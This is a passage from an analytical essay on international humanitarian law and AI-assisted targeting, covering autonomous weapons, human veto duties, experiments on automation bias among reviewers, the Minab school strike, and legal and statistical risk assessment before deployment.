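Jensen is right that no clause of Article 57 requires a person to approve every target. His argument is less persuasive about the weapons that armies have now, because much of it concerns what machines may be able to do one day. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that present technology can't make human-like judgements. An army whose own tests show that its weapon can't recognise a wounded soldier can't rely on the possibility that a later model will. Jensen also stresses that states haven't agreed to require human involvement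 in selecting targets. The CCW's expert group affirmed in 2019 that human judgement is "essential" to lawful use, but it left open when people must exercise it.

Jensen and the ICRC both hold the commander responsible and expect a weapon to have some way of breaking off an attack. They disagree about whether software can be trusted to do this. That depends partly on what kinds of errors the system makes. If a system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and relies on the same sensors to detect the mistake, it will probably not detect it, and a person with another source of information may be the only effective check.

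### Weapons that nobody can recall

Soldiers have always used weapons that they can't call back. Simmons (2016) lists an arrow that has left the bow, a live grenade thrown into a tank's hatch and a nuclear weapon released from a bomber. Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem back to the first person who threw a rock in anger. If the law required that every attack could be stopped after launch, it would forbid most artillery, and no state reads it that way. Before launch, the attacker must still call off an attack that has become unlawful.

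An autonomous weapon may strike hours after launch at a place that nobody chose, whereas an artillery shell usually lands soon after firing at a place the gunner chose. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance in any minute that a civilian will come fatally close to a target. If the minutes are independent, the risk is 0.1% over a one-minute flight and 1 − 0.999^540, or about 42%, over a nine-hour search.

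Mines act even longer after the last human decision, but states restricted them heavily and most later banned the anti-personnel kind, so they are poor support for the view that delay doesn't matter. Simmons observes that weapons that destroy long after activation tend to cause humanitarian concern, although he attributes the trouble with mines more to imprecision than to delay. An error profile measures a targeting system's imprecision, but the longer the delay, the further conditions may have drifted from those in the test.

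### Could a veto cost lives?

Heller (2023) starts his case for autonomous weapons from human bias and emotion. He argues that critics compare the machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never panics. He considers it "only a matter of time" before machines comply with IHL better than people do. If he is right, a duty to let people overrule machines could increase wrongful deaths.

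How serious this objection is depends on what the person can do. Someone who can only refuse attacks can't add targets, but a refusal can still lead to deaths if an incoming missile gets through, a fighter escapes and later kills, or the attack is delayed until a family has come home. A power to make the weapon fire when its software would not is more dangerous, because the person could then cause a wrongful strike that would not otherwise have happened. A duty to provide a veto doesn't require that power, and a sensible version would leave it out.

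Suppose a human reviewer refuses half of all wrong nominations and 5% of correct ones. If 10% of nominations are wrong, then in every 2,000 he spares 100 people and lets 90 lawful targets go. If only 0.1% are wrong, he spares one person and lets about 100 lawful targets go. As the software improves, the same review spares fewer people but lets about as many lawful targets go, until the law may no longer require it. Heller's objection can therefore defeat a duty to provide human approval in some conditions, but it doesn't show that the duty is never justified.

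Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, replied in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that people and machines rarely work separately. Programmers choose the data and the features, the software shapes what officers see, and the officers act on it. British defence policy calls this human-machine teaming the default approach. Bo also asks how anyone can compare human and machine errors when statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

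Bo fears that separating human errors from machine errors puts responsibility in the wrong place. After some aviation accidents, pilots were still blamed even though computers had taken over more and more of the flying. Courts might likewise blame the operator nearest to a wrongful strike, even if the system's design made the mistake almost inevitable. Any veto duty carries this risk. An officer with 20 seconds to review a name has little control over the result, but his signature makes him easy to blame.

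Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that his standard is relative. An army may use an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers would, and the state has to prove that it does. He thinks autonomous weapons could meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. People in human-machine teams, he adds, sometimes distrust accurate machines as well as trust inaccurate ones. He wants humans in the loop only where the weapon is untrustworthy.

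Heller is right that this is an empirical question. But he puts the burden of proof on the state, so the missing statistics count against it. He cites psychological experiments and figures on how accurately soldiers shoot, but shooting accuracy doesn't measure whether soldiers aim at the right person.

He also argues that IHL depends mostly on visible facts, such as a uniform or raised hands, which suits machines. He allows for exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns. Surrender may be another exception, although he counts it among the easy cases. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. Engineers could make a weapon hold its fire at any white flag, but that wouldn't spare an unconscious soldier, who can't wave one.

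The relevant comparison for a duty to give a human a veto is between the machine alone and the machine with a person. Experiments on human review can help make this comparison.

### A warship's defence against missiles

The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives anti-missile systems on warships as an example of fully autonomous weapons already in use. Firing in self-defence still counts as an attack under Additional Protocol I. If five missiles appear 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, the crew has 50 seconds, or ten for each missile. Requiring a human to approve every shot could get the crew killed, and in open sea it would spare hardly any civilians. Such approval isn't feasible there, so existing law doesn't require it.

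Deactivation is different because the operator is on board, needs no radio link, and may notice that one of the approaching objects is a civilian aircraft. Keeping him at the switch has very little downside. The rules on precautions therefore support deactivation, aborting a single engagement when there is time, and advance limits, such as restricting the automatic mode to certain directions and speeds and using it only when an attack is likely. For operations at sea, Article 57(4) requires "reasonable" precautions, which probably makes little difference here.

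A ship's crew sailing under a busy air route may have to leave the automatic mode off and approve each target until a threat appears. Few navies would want a rule requiring human approval in all circumstances, which would have to come from policy or a new treaty.

### A munition that hunts radars

Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours over an area that a person has chosen and attack enemy radars that match its settings. A military radar is a military objective by nature, so its status is fairly stable, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry families by the afternoon. But people can move close to a radar during those nine hours, and a civilian transmitter may resemble a military one.

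Existing law requires advance limits here, because without them the commander can't judge the possible strikes when she launches the weapon. These limits can also be easy to apply. In the earlier example, cutting the search from nine hours to one reduces the risk from 42% to about 6%, and she may be able to do this by launching later.

Existing law doesn't require a person to approve the attack on each radar. But if the army has an equally effective munition that an operator can call off, then under the ICRC's reasoning the commander may have to choose it, especially near a town. Over empty desert, the choice might make no difference to civilians. Aborting an attack or deactivating the munition depends on a radio link, which an enemy with air defences will probably try to jam. If the link fails, a munition that then destroys itself or flies to a safe area protects civilians better than one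 that keeps searching for targets.

International humanitarian law (IHL) also does not expressly limit autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restore that limit to their draft text, and describes such restrictions as additional to existing IHL. Without the limit, a munition that targets buses carrying troops is not unlawful in itself, but launching it where civilian buses could be expected to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack.

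### A named man at home

Suppose software like Lavender recommends a strike on a named man in his house. The officer who receives the recommendation may have hours to consider it, unlike the ship's crew. If he approves it, he is deciding upon an attack, so he has a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Jensen's argument doesn't relieve him of that duty, because the software has only nominated the man and hasn't done the rest of the analysis. In a 2019 passage that Jensen quotes, the ICRC said that decision-support systems must "enable combatants to make these judgements".

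Existing law therefore supports requiring human approval most strongly in this case, and the officer must do more than sign. If an hour of checking could show that the phone now belongs to the man's brother, and waiting would not sacrifice a significant military advantage, the officer has to check. But the law doesn't prescribe a minimum review time, a second reviewer, or protection for an officer who refuses too many names. Only policy or a new rule can add such requirements. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires two people to confirm a biometric match.

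The power to abort also matters, because the man may leave or his children may come home between the approval and the strike. Article 57(2)(b) applies directly to such changes. Since the attacker must keep gathering information where feasible, someone should watch the house until the pilot can no longer hold back the bomb. A pilot who sees children arrive can't ignore them just because someone else approved the target.

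The duty of constant care gives some support to withdrawing the software ("deactivation") when a new sample shows that its errors have increased. It also gives some support to limits set in advance, such as a stricter threshold or a ban on using the software in districts where nobody has tested it.

An army could also remove the officer. Bo notes that engineers can modify such systems to work without a person in the loop, and this one would then be an autonomous weapon aimed at people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations. Existing law doesn't ban all such weapons, but the ICRC's working paper proposes a paragraph that would. Until states adopt it, a lawyer who objects to removing the officer has to show that this system can't meet the existing rules where the army intends to use it, and she will need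 its error profile to do so.

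## How often human reviewers catch a machine's errors

A reviewing officer's detection rate is the share of the system's wrong target nominations that he rejects. His power to refuse a target protects civilians only to the extent that he uses it on those nominations. An army that removes him no longer catches the errors he would have rejected, which could be most of the system's errors or almost none.

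### What a reviewer leaves on the list

In the earlier example, the software nominated 900 fighters and 990 protected people. Suppose a careful officer rejects 80% of the wrong nominations and 10% of the right ones by mistake. That leaves 810 fighters and 198 protected people on the list, so about 20% of it is wrong. If a hurried officer rejects 30% of the wrong nominations and 5% of the right ones, 855 fighters and 693 protected people remain, and about 45% of the list is wrong. The hurried officer lets through 495 more protected people despite having the same veto.

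Refusing a lot of names isn't enough either. An officer who refuses half the list at random halves the number of wrongful strikes, but 52% of the remaining names are still wrong. In symbols, let w be the share of nominations that are wrong before review, h the detection rate, and r the share of right nominations that the reviewer rejects. Then:

share wrong after review = w(1 − h) / [w(1 − h) + (1 − w)(1 − r)]

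If h equals r, the result is w. Review improves the list only if the officer rejects a larger share of the wrong names than of the right ones.

| Threshold and reviewer | Fighters left on the list | Protected people left on the list | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, no review | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| Lower threshold, random refusals | 450 | 495 | 52% |
| Lower threshold, hurried officer | 855 | 693 | 45% |
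| Lower threshold, careful officer | 810 | 198 | 20% |
| Higher threshold, no review | 600 | 99 | 14% |
| Higher threshold, careful officer | 540 | 20 | 4% |

Raising the threshold without review leaves half as many protected people on the list as the careful officer does at the lower threshold, but it also drops another 210 fighters. Combining the higher threshold with careful review is safest for civilians. The last row may overstate the benefit, because the civilians still on the list at a stricter threshold are the ones who look most like fighters, and the officer may find them harder to spot too.

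### Giving way to a machine that guesses

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people defer to a machine in a simulated drone war. Volunteers saw eight pictures of places, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot, which had told them that it could be wrong, then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. The volunteers answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

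In the first experiment, 135 people from a university reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, 423 people recruited online reversed their answer in 67.3% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98% of the time, so they almost never corrected a mistake they shared with the robot.

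"Overtrust" is a fair name for this, since the advice was worthless. But the volunteers could no longer see the symbol to check their answers, and they rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. Someone who barely remembers a picture and believes the robot is competent isn't foolish to defer to it. The result applies best to reviewers with no evidence of their own. Holbrook and colleagues didn't design the task to resemble military targeting, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

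In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They usually then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate of changing answers was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. A moderate background in AI may therefore make people more deferential than a minimal one. These rates don't measure errors, because the advice was right or wrong at random and some of the people who changed their answers were correcting a mistake.

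### Cadets and military personnel

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the algorithm was wrong about one of the easier images, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

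The 92% figure probably overstates how often the cadets caught the algorithm's errors. The analysis appears to count cadets who had already made the same error, and so had no reason to switch, among those who didn't follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, that figure includes people who started with the right answer and kept it, so it probably overstates their distrust of the algorithm.

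The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. Among the civilians, the difference was small. Military reviewers may therefore use a system's error profile if the army shows it to them.

The largest experiment on military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In an essay on the results, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians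 were at risk. The study found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

This is the best evidence against the common assumption that soldiers approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny. It doesn't show that they catch its errors, because the comparison measured willingness to approve a strike. An officer who distrusts every recommendation equally, like one who refuses half the list at random, doesn't separate the wrong recommendations from the right ones.

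The finding is also hard to reconcile with the reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's nominations. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted. Alternatively, soldiers may be sceptical when a researcher asks them about one strike, but less so when a superior wants more targets quickly.

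Even after people have worked with a machine for months, it doesn't seem to influence them more than a human adviser would. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even though more civilians would die, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Nearly all of them changed it again after the adviser recommended the opposite. The dilemma had no correct answer. Every cadet also received advice, so some might have changed their minds without it.

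Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, put people in simulated battlefield scenes where they had to shoot or hold fire. Software that labelled objects on the screen made no significant difference in simple scenes where participants trusted their own eyes. This fits the contrast between Holbrook's volunteers, who had only a fading memory to rely on, and the West Point cadets, whose easier pictures showed enough detail for them to work out the answer.

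Most of the people in these experiments were students, cadets or online volunteers with little practice, and nobody would die if they were wrong. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a face-matching study, found that participants' accuracy fell steeply when the AI was wrong, but suggests that they may have agreed with it more readily because their errors had no consequences. In war, the consequences could also push reviewers towards approval if their superiors punish refusals and rarely investigate wrongful strikes.

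The experiments also used far more bad advice than an army would accept from a good system. About half the advice in the aircraft task was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of other research, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer's detection rate may therefore fall as the software improves, so a rate measured on an early version may be too high for later ones.

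### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software tracks and classifies approaching objects. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns partly to failures in its automated tracking and in the system for telling friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. It is hard to say how much the crews were to blame, because this practice encouraged them to accept the software's classifications.

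The opposite failure occurred in 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information. A rule telling crews to distrust their software would not have saved the passengers, though it might have saved the three airmen in 2003.

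### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, Iran. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission put the total at 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

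Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI, Bloomberg reported. It also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, but this was his opinion rather than the finding of an inquiry.

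The official investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, O'Connor reported. The headline of Erfan's article is overstated, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI for the strike.

Palantir's denial and the reports of over-reliance on AI could both be true. If the old images showed a military building where the school now stood, software that processed them flawlessly and an officer who studied them for an hour would both have misidentified the school. A new satellite image could have helped more than another hour of review. If Bloomberg's account is right, a human veto may well have existed in Minab and made no difference.

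US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using more AI is a reasonable remedy if it checks each target file against newer information, but it will repeat the error if it only rereads the same file.

### What helps a reviewer catch errors

Time is the most obvious requirement. At 20 seconds per name, one officer can go through the 1,890 nominations in ten and a half hours. At half an hour per name, the work takes 945 hours, or about eight days for ten officers on twelve-hour shifts, and some of the fighters will have moved by then. Shereshevsky imagines an army whose analysts used to find 100 targets a year and whose software now proposes 50 a day. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to decide on recommendations that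 nobody could fully audit in that time.

Little direct evidence exists on how many errors an extra minute of review catches. In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answer about 3.5 percentage points more often after an algorithm's advice, but those rounds had both less time and worse pictures, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. Limiting shift length may matter as much as setting a minimum time per case. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that tired operators became more confident in their false alarms.

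The case is stronger for independent information, meaning evidence the machine didn't use. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes earlier studies in which combining people's judgements with an algorithm's was more accurate than using either alone. In one, a single facial examiner and an algorithm together made no mistakes. For a targeting officer, independent information might come from a new drone flight or a source who knows the street, though a drone sent to watch one house is unavailable to watch others.

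A second reviewer adds much less without such information. Suppose two officers are each as good as the careful one, and either can refuse a name. If their errors are independent, they miss 4% of the wrong nominations, or about 40 protected people, and reject 19% of the right ones, or 171 fighters. But if both read the same misleading file, the second officer may catch almost none of the errors the first one missed.

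An army can also ask the officer to judge a file before seeing the software's verdict. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that this reduces reliance on wrong advice. But Holbrook's volunteers also answered before they saw the robot's answer, and most of them still deferred to it. Judging first probably works only if the officer has enough evidence to form a view. He also needs to see the evidence against a target. War on the Rocks (2026) warns of systems that filter out competing hypotheses and show a commander one "best" target, which leaves him nothing to compare it with.

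Test cases are the most practical way to find out whether human review works. The army mixes files it knows to be false into the queue and counts how many the officer rejects. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures. If an officer rejects 6 of 20 test files, his true detection rate could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. If he rejects 60 of 200, the range narrows to between 24% and 37%. The extra files take up reviewing time. They must also never reach a pilot, and files about invented people are safer than files about real ones in case one does.

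Test cases may also make reviewers more alert, but this is less certain. People who search for something rare tend to miss it more often, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivation and feedback about errors reduced this problem. Test files would make wrong nominations less rare and give the officer feedback, so they might have a similar effect. However, the experiments didn't involve targeting, and the feedback was made up.

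The comparison between cadets and civilians gives some support for training, but the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets got 77% of the practice images right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and took the test three years later. General knowledge of AI didn't predict who would follow bad advice in that comparison, and the nine-country survey suggests that a short introductory course could make people more deferential. Training on the system's typical errors seems more promising, because an officer who knows that the system makes mistakes about long tools at dusk can check what a man is carrying.

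This training takes officers away from their work, and the army has to repeat it whenever an update changes the errors. It should probably include practice without the software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased system kept making its mistakes after the researchers took its advice away. According to *The message matters*, when software that marks suspicious areas in breast scans overlooks a cancer, the people reading the scans miss it more often than they would without the software.

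Freedom to refuse has the least experimental support, because none of these experiments punished anyone for refusing. The evidence comes mostly from testimony, such as the Israeli officer's account of constant pressure for more targets, and from arguments about how armies work. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine, command climate and the criteria for evaluating officers determine whether they treat judgement as an obligation or a hindrance. Kahn and colleagues argue that if procedures require soldiers to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with operator bias.

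Protecting officers who refuse will let some real targets escape, since a few officers will refuse too often. An army can limit this by having someone re-examine random samples of both refusals and approvals with equal care. If it re-examines only the refusals, officers will soon learn that approving a name is safer for them.

### What a duty would have to specify

An officer who rushes through approvals still complies fully with a rule that a human must approve every target. A minimum review time might not change his behaviour, because he could wait half an hour without looking at the file. The rule therefore has to include a measurable result.

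A single minimum detection rate for all operations would be a poor choice, because the rate an army needs depends on what share of the names on the list are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the commander wants no more than 5% of the names to be wrong after review, and that her officers reject 10% of the right ones. If 52% of the names are wrong before review, the officers have to catch about 96% of them. If 9% are wrong, as in the town with 10,000 fighters, they have to catch about 53%. The experiments give no reason to think an army can count on catching 96%, so where 52% of the names are wrong, she would have to raise the threshold or stop using the software.

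For the veto to be more than formal approval, the duty would have to require at least the following:

- The army sets a maximum share of wrong nominations after review, and works out the detection rate that its reviewers need for the place and the threshold in use.
- It measures that rate with test files, along with the share of right nominations that reviewers refuse. Otherwise, an officer could score perfectly by refusing everything.
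- Each reviewer sees at least one recent source that the software didn't use, with its date.
- Commanders limit the number of cases per shift, so that a longer list means more reviewers or fewer strikes.
- Reviewers can refuse or postpone a strike without harm to their careers.
- The army restricts or suspends the system when the measured rate falls below the required one.

For an autonomous weapon, the reviewer is the operator who can abort an attack. Testing how often operators catch the weapon's errors has to take place in a simulator running at the weapon's real speed. If they can't recognise a wrong target in the seconds available, their abort button doesn't count as a safeguard.

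Current US and Australian policies don't specify how many of a machine's errors a human reviewer must catch, so an officer in either country could approve every name on a target list without breaking a rule on error detection. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons doesn't cover decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard, according to The Cove.

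## Risk assessment before and during deployment

Before an army puts a system into use, it has to work out how many wrong nominations its reviewers must catch. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must already examine new weapons at that stage under Article 36. But a lawyer can complete that examination without estimating how many civilians the system will mark as targets in the town where the army plans to use it.

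### What a legal review has to decide

In an Article 36 review, a state determines whether a weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but nobody can foresee every circumstance. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute, Kwik (2025) notes that many lawyers therefore judge a weapon only by its normal expected use at the time of the review. For software, the result then depends heavily on how the ministry describes that use. "Identifying enemy fighters" covers use in both an empty desert and a crowded town, and the same system might be acceptable in one but not the other.

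Kwik sees growing agreement that states outside the Protocol have a more basic customary duty to make sure they can use their weapons lawfully. The United States requires legal reviews under its own policy.

Compliance with Article 36 seems poor, although nobody can count the reviews reliably because few governments disclose how they conduct them. Kwik quotes rules from several that do. Britain reviews weapons at key milestones in procurement and again whenever a system's use or capability changes. Australia reviews weapons again after modifying them, and Belgium reopens a review if relevant new information appears. These rules describe procedures and don't show what any reviewer concluded about a targeting system.

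Decision-support software may escape Article 36 because lawyers disagree about whether it is a means or method of warfare. The software doesn't fire anything, and if every aid to targeting counted, a state would have to review its maps and spreadsheets. But a program like Lavender changes whom an army attacks, how many people and how quickly, and it seems reasonable to call that a method. A workable rule would be to review any software that nominates particular people or objects for attack. Kwik assumes that reviews should cover decision support but doesn't argue the point. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole software-run chain of steps leading to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would require new official definitions.

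### Assessing the software in the town

A structured risk assessment starts with a written statement of the intended use. In the running example, the software will nominate suspected fighters for one month from among the town's 100,000 people, and an officer must approve each strike. If the army later wants to use the software in another town or for another purpose, the assessors start again.

They then break the error profile down by condition. The software finds 900 of the 1,000 fighters and wrongly marks 990 protected people, but the commander can't tell from those totals what to change. Suppose 400 of the wrong nominations and 90 of the right ones come from images taken at dusk. Ignoring dusk images would then spare more than four protected people for each additional fighter missed, compared with about three for raising the threshold.

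Assessors have to estimate how many nominations lead to strikes before they can calculate the expected harm from errors. Suppose the army can find and attack half of the people left on its list, and each strike also kills one bystander on average. The table applies these assumptions to the thresholds and the careful officer from the earlier examples, and includes dusk images.

| Measures | Strikes on fighters | Wrongful strikes | Civilian deaths |
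|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, no review | 450 | 495 | 1,440 |
| Lower threshold, careful officer | 405 | 99 | 603 |
| Higher threshold, no review | 300 | about 50 | 399 |
| Higher threshold, careful officer | 270 | about 10 | 290 |

Together, the two measures reduce wrongful strikes from 495 to about 10. Civilian deaths fall much less steeply, because 270 of the remaining 290 deaths occur in strikes on correctly identified fighters. An assessor who looked only at misidentification would have reported only 20 of these deaths.

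The remaining risk depends on how well the measures work in practice. If the officer is hurried and rejects only 30% of the wrong nominations instead of 80%, the army should expect about 35 wrongful strikes instead of ten. If the town has 500 fighters instead of the estimated 1,000, the share of wrong names after careful review rises from 4% to 7%, but the number of wrongly marked people on the list stays at about 20. An assessor can therefore estimate how many civilians the system puts in danger without knowing how many fighters the town has.

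Someone then has to accept that risk in writing, under her name, or refuse it. She needs the authority to keep the system out of use. Otherwise the reviewing officer will tend to take the blame for wrongful strikes.

The assessment should also list the events that would require a new one, such as a software update, a lower threshold, a change of season or the flight of half the population. The number of wrongful strikes can also be a trigger. If the army expects ten in 280 strikes, it should expect about two in the first 56. If the estimate is right and the errors are independent, the chance of six or more by then is less than 2%, so a sixth confirmed error is a good reason to stop. Investigators won't find every error, which is a reason to stop sooner.

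### How much a test can show

A test without any errors doesn't prove that a system makes none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually take as their upper bound the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without an error, testers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without an error.

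The commander may well need a rate that low, since a 10% limit on wrong nominations would let the software wrongly mark only about 0.1% of protected people in her town. To show that the software meets this limit, testers would have to run it on about 3,000 people they know to be protected without a single wrong mark. If it makes one error, they need about 4,700 people, and if it makes two, about 6,300. Even a system with a true error rate of one in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 trials, in which case it would fail this first test.

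Checking a few hundred cases is enough to reveal a high error rate, but not to establish that the rate is very low. If the Israeli staff who sampled Lavender's nominations checked 300 and found 30 errors, the true error rate was plausibly between 7% and 14%.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real conditions of use. Three thousand video frames of the same 30 people are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. To show a rate below one in 1,000 separately for day and dusk in each of two districts, the testers need about 12,000 trials. Showing that rate for a particular group of people likewise takes about 3,000 trials from that group. A random sample of 3,000 protected people from the town would include only about 150 of the police officers, rescue workers and fighters' relatives whom the software is most likely to mark. Even if it marked none of them, the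 testers could say only that its error rate for this group was below about 2%.

Assaad and Dorsey think it is almost impossible to collect data that cover every aspect of a battlefield, and add that simulations can't fully reproduce one. Some faults also appear only under very specific conditions. Kwik imagines drones that mistake civilians for fighters only when the camera sees a regional clothing pattern from a particular angle. If such views make up one image in 10,000, a test with 3,000 random images has a 74% chance of including none of them.

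Longer tests help, but an army can also narrow its claims about the software. If it has tested the software only by day and in one district, it can restrict use to those conditions.

### How much risk is acceptable

Whoever signs the assessment needs a standard for deciding whether ten wrongful strikes are too many.

The simplest standard is a fixed ceiling on the share of wrong names left after review. If the ceiling is 5%, the stricter threshold with a careful officer passes at 4%. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a judgement. But an army already below the ceiling has no reason to adopt another measure, even one that would halve its errors with little effort. The ceiling also doesn't limit how many people die, since 5% of a long list can be far more people than 10% of a short one.

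Alexander Blanchard, Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo propose a more flexible scheme in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapting a framework inspired by the UN's climate panel. Assessors would place a weapon's risks in a matrix by likelihood and severity, and a forum of stakeholders would deliberate on how much risk to tolerate. This suits risks that nobody can quantify precisely. But a matrix can hide large differences, since ten wrongful strikes and 99 could both count as "likely" and "severe". Deciding whom the forum should represent is a harder problem. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of defining the global community whose tolerance for risk should count, and the people living where the weapon is used bear most of the danger but are among the least likely to be included.

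Another standard, roughly Heller's test for autonomous weapons, is that the system must do no worse than the human process it replaces. This stops an army from rejecting software that would make fewer mistakes than its officers. But suppose officers without software nominated 100 people a month, eight of them wrongly. With the software, the stricter threshold and careful review, they nominate 560, 20 of them wrongly. The share of wrong names has fallen from 8% to under 4%, but the number of people wrongly marked has more than doubled. The standard therefore has to specify whether it compares error rates or total errors. It is also easiest to meet for the armies that were most careless before, and few armies have measured their own errors well enough to apply it.

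Requiring risk to be as low as feasible is the standard closest to the existing duty to take precautions. A target list with a 4% error rate would fail if excluding images taken at dusk could cut the rate to 2% without dropping many fighters from the list. The weakness of this standard is that a very dangerous system can pass if nobody can feasibly improve it.

A sensible army would start with what is feasible, then set a risk limit above which it would not use the system, however few alternatives it had. The comparison with human performance is still useful for deciding whether to buy the software.

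### American and British practice

The United States has published the most detailed rules of any government. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against enemies who adapt. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before use. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that a legal review is complete. Before the weapon goes into use, they must also verify that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

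Many systems do not need approval from these officials. A supervised automatic gun that defends a ship against missiles is exempt, and so is any weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected. A new munition that finds and attacks radars by itself would need both approvals, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived them because of an urgent military need. The directive does not cover decision-support software or the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

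The directive tells designers to "minimize" the probability and consequences of failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The glossary reasonably adds that this doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. But the directive doesn't specify an acceptable level, and leaves one of the Pentagon's under secretaries to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

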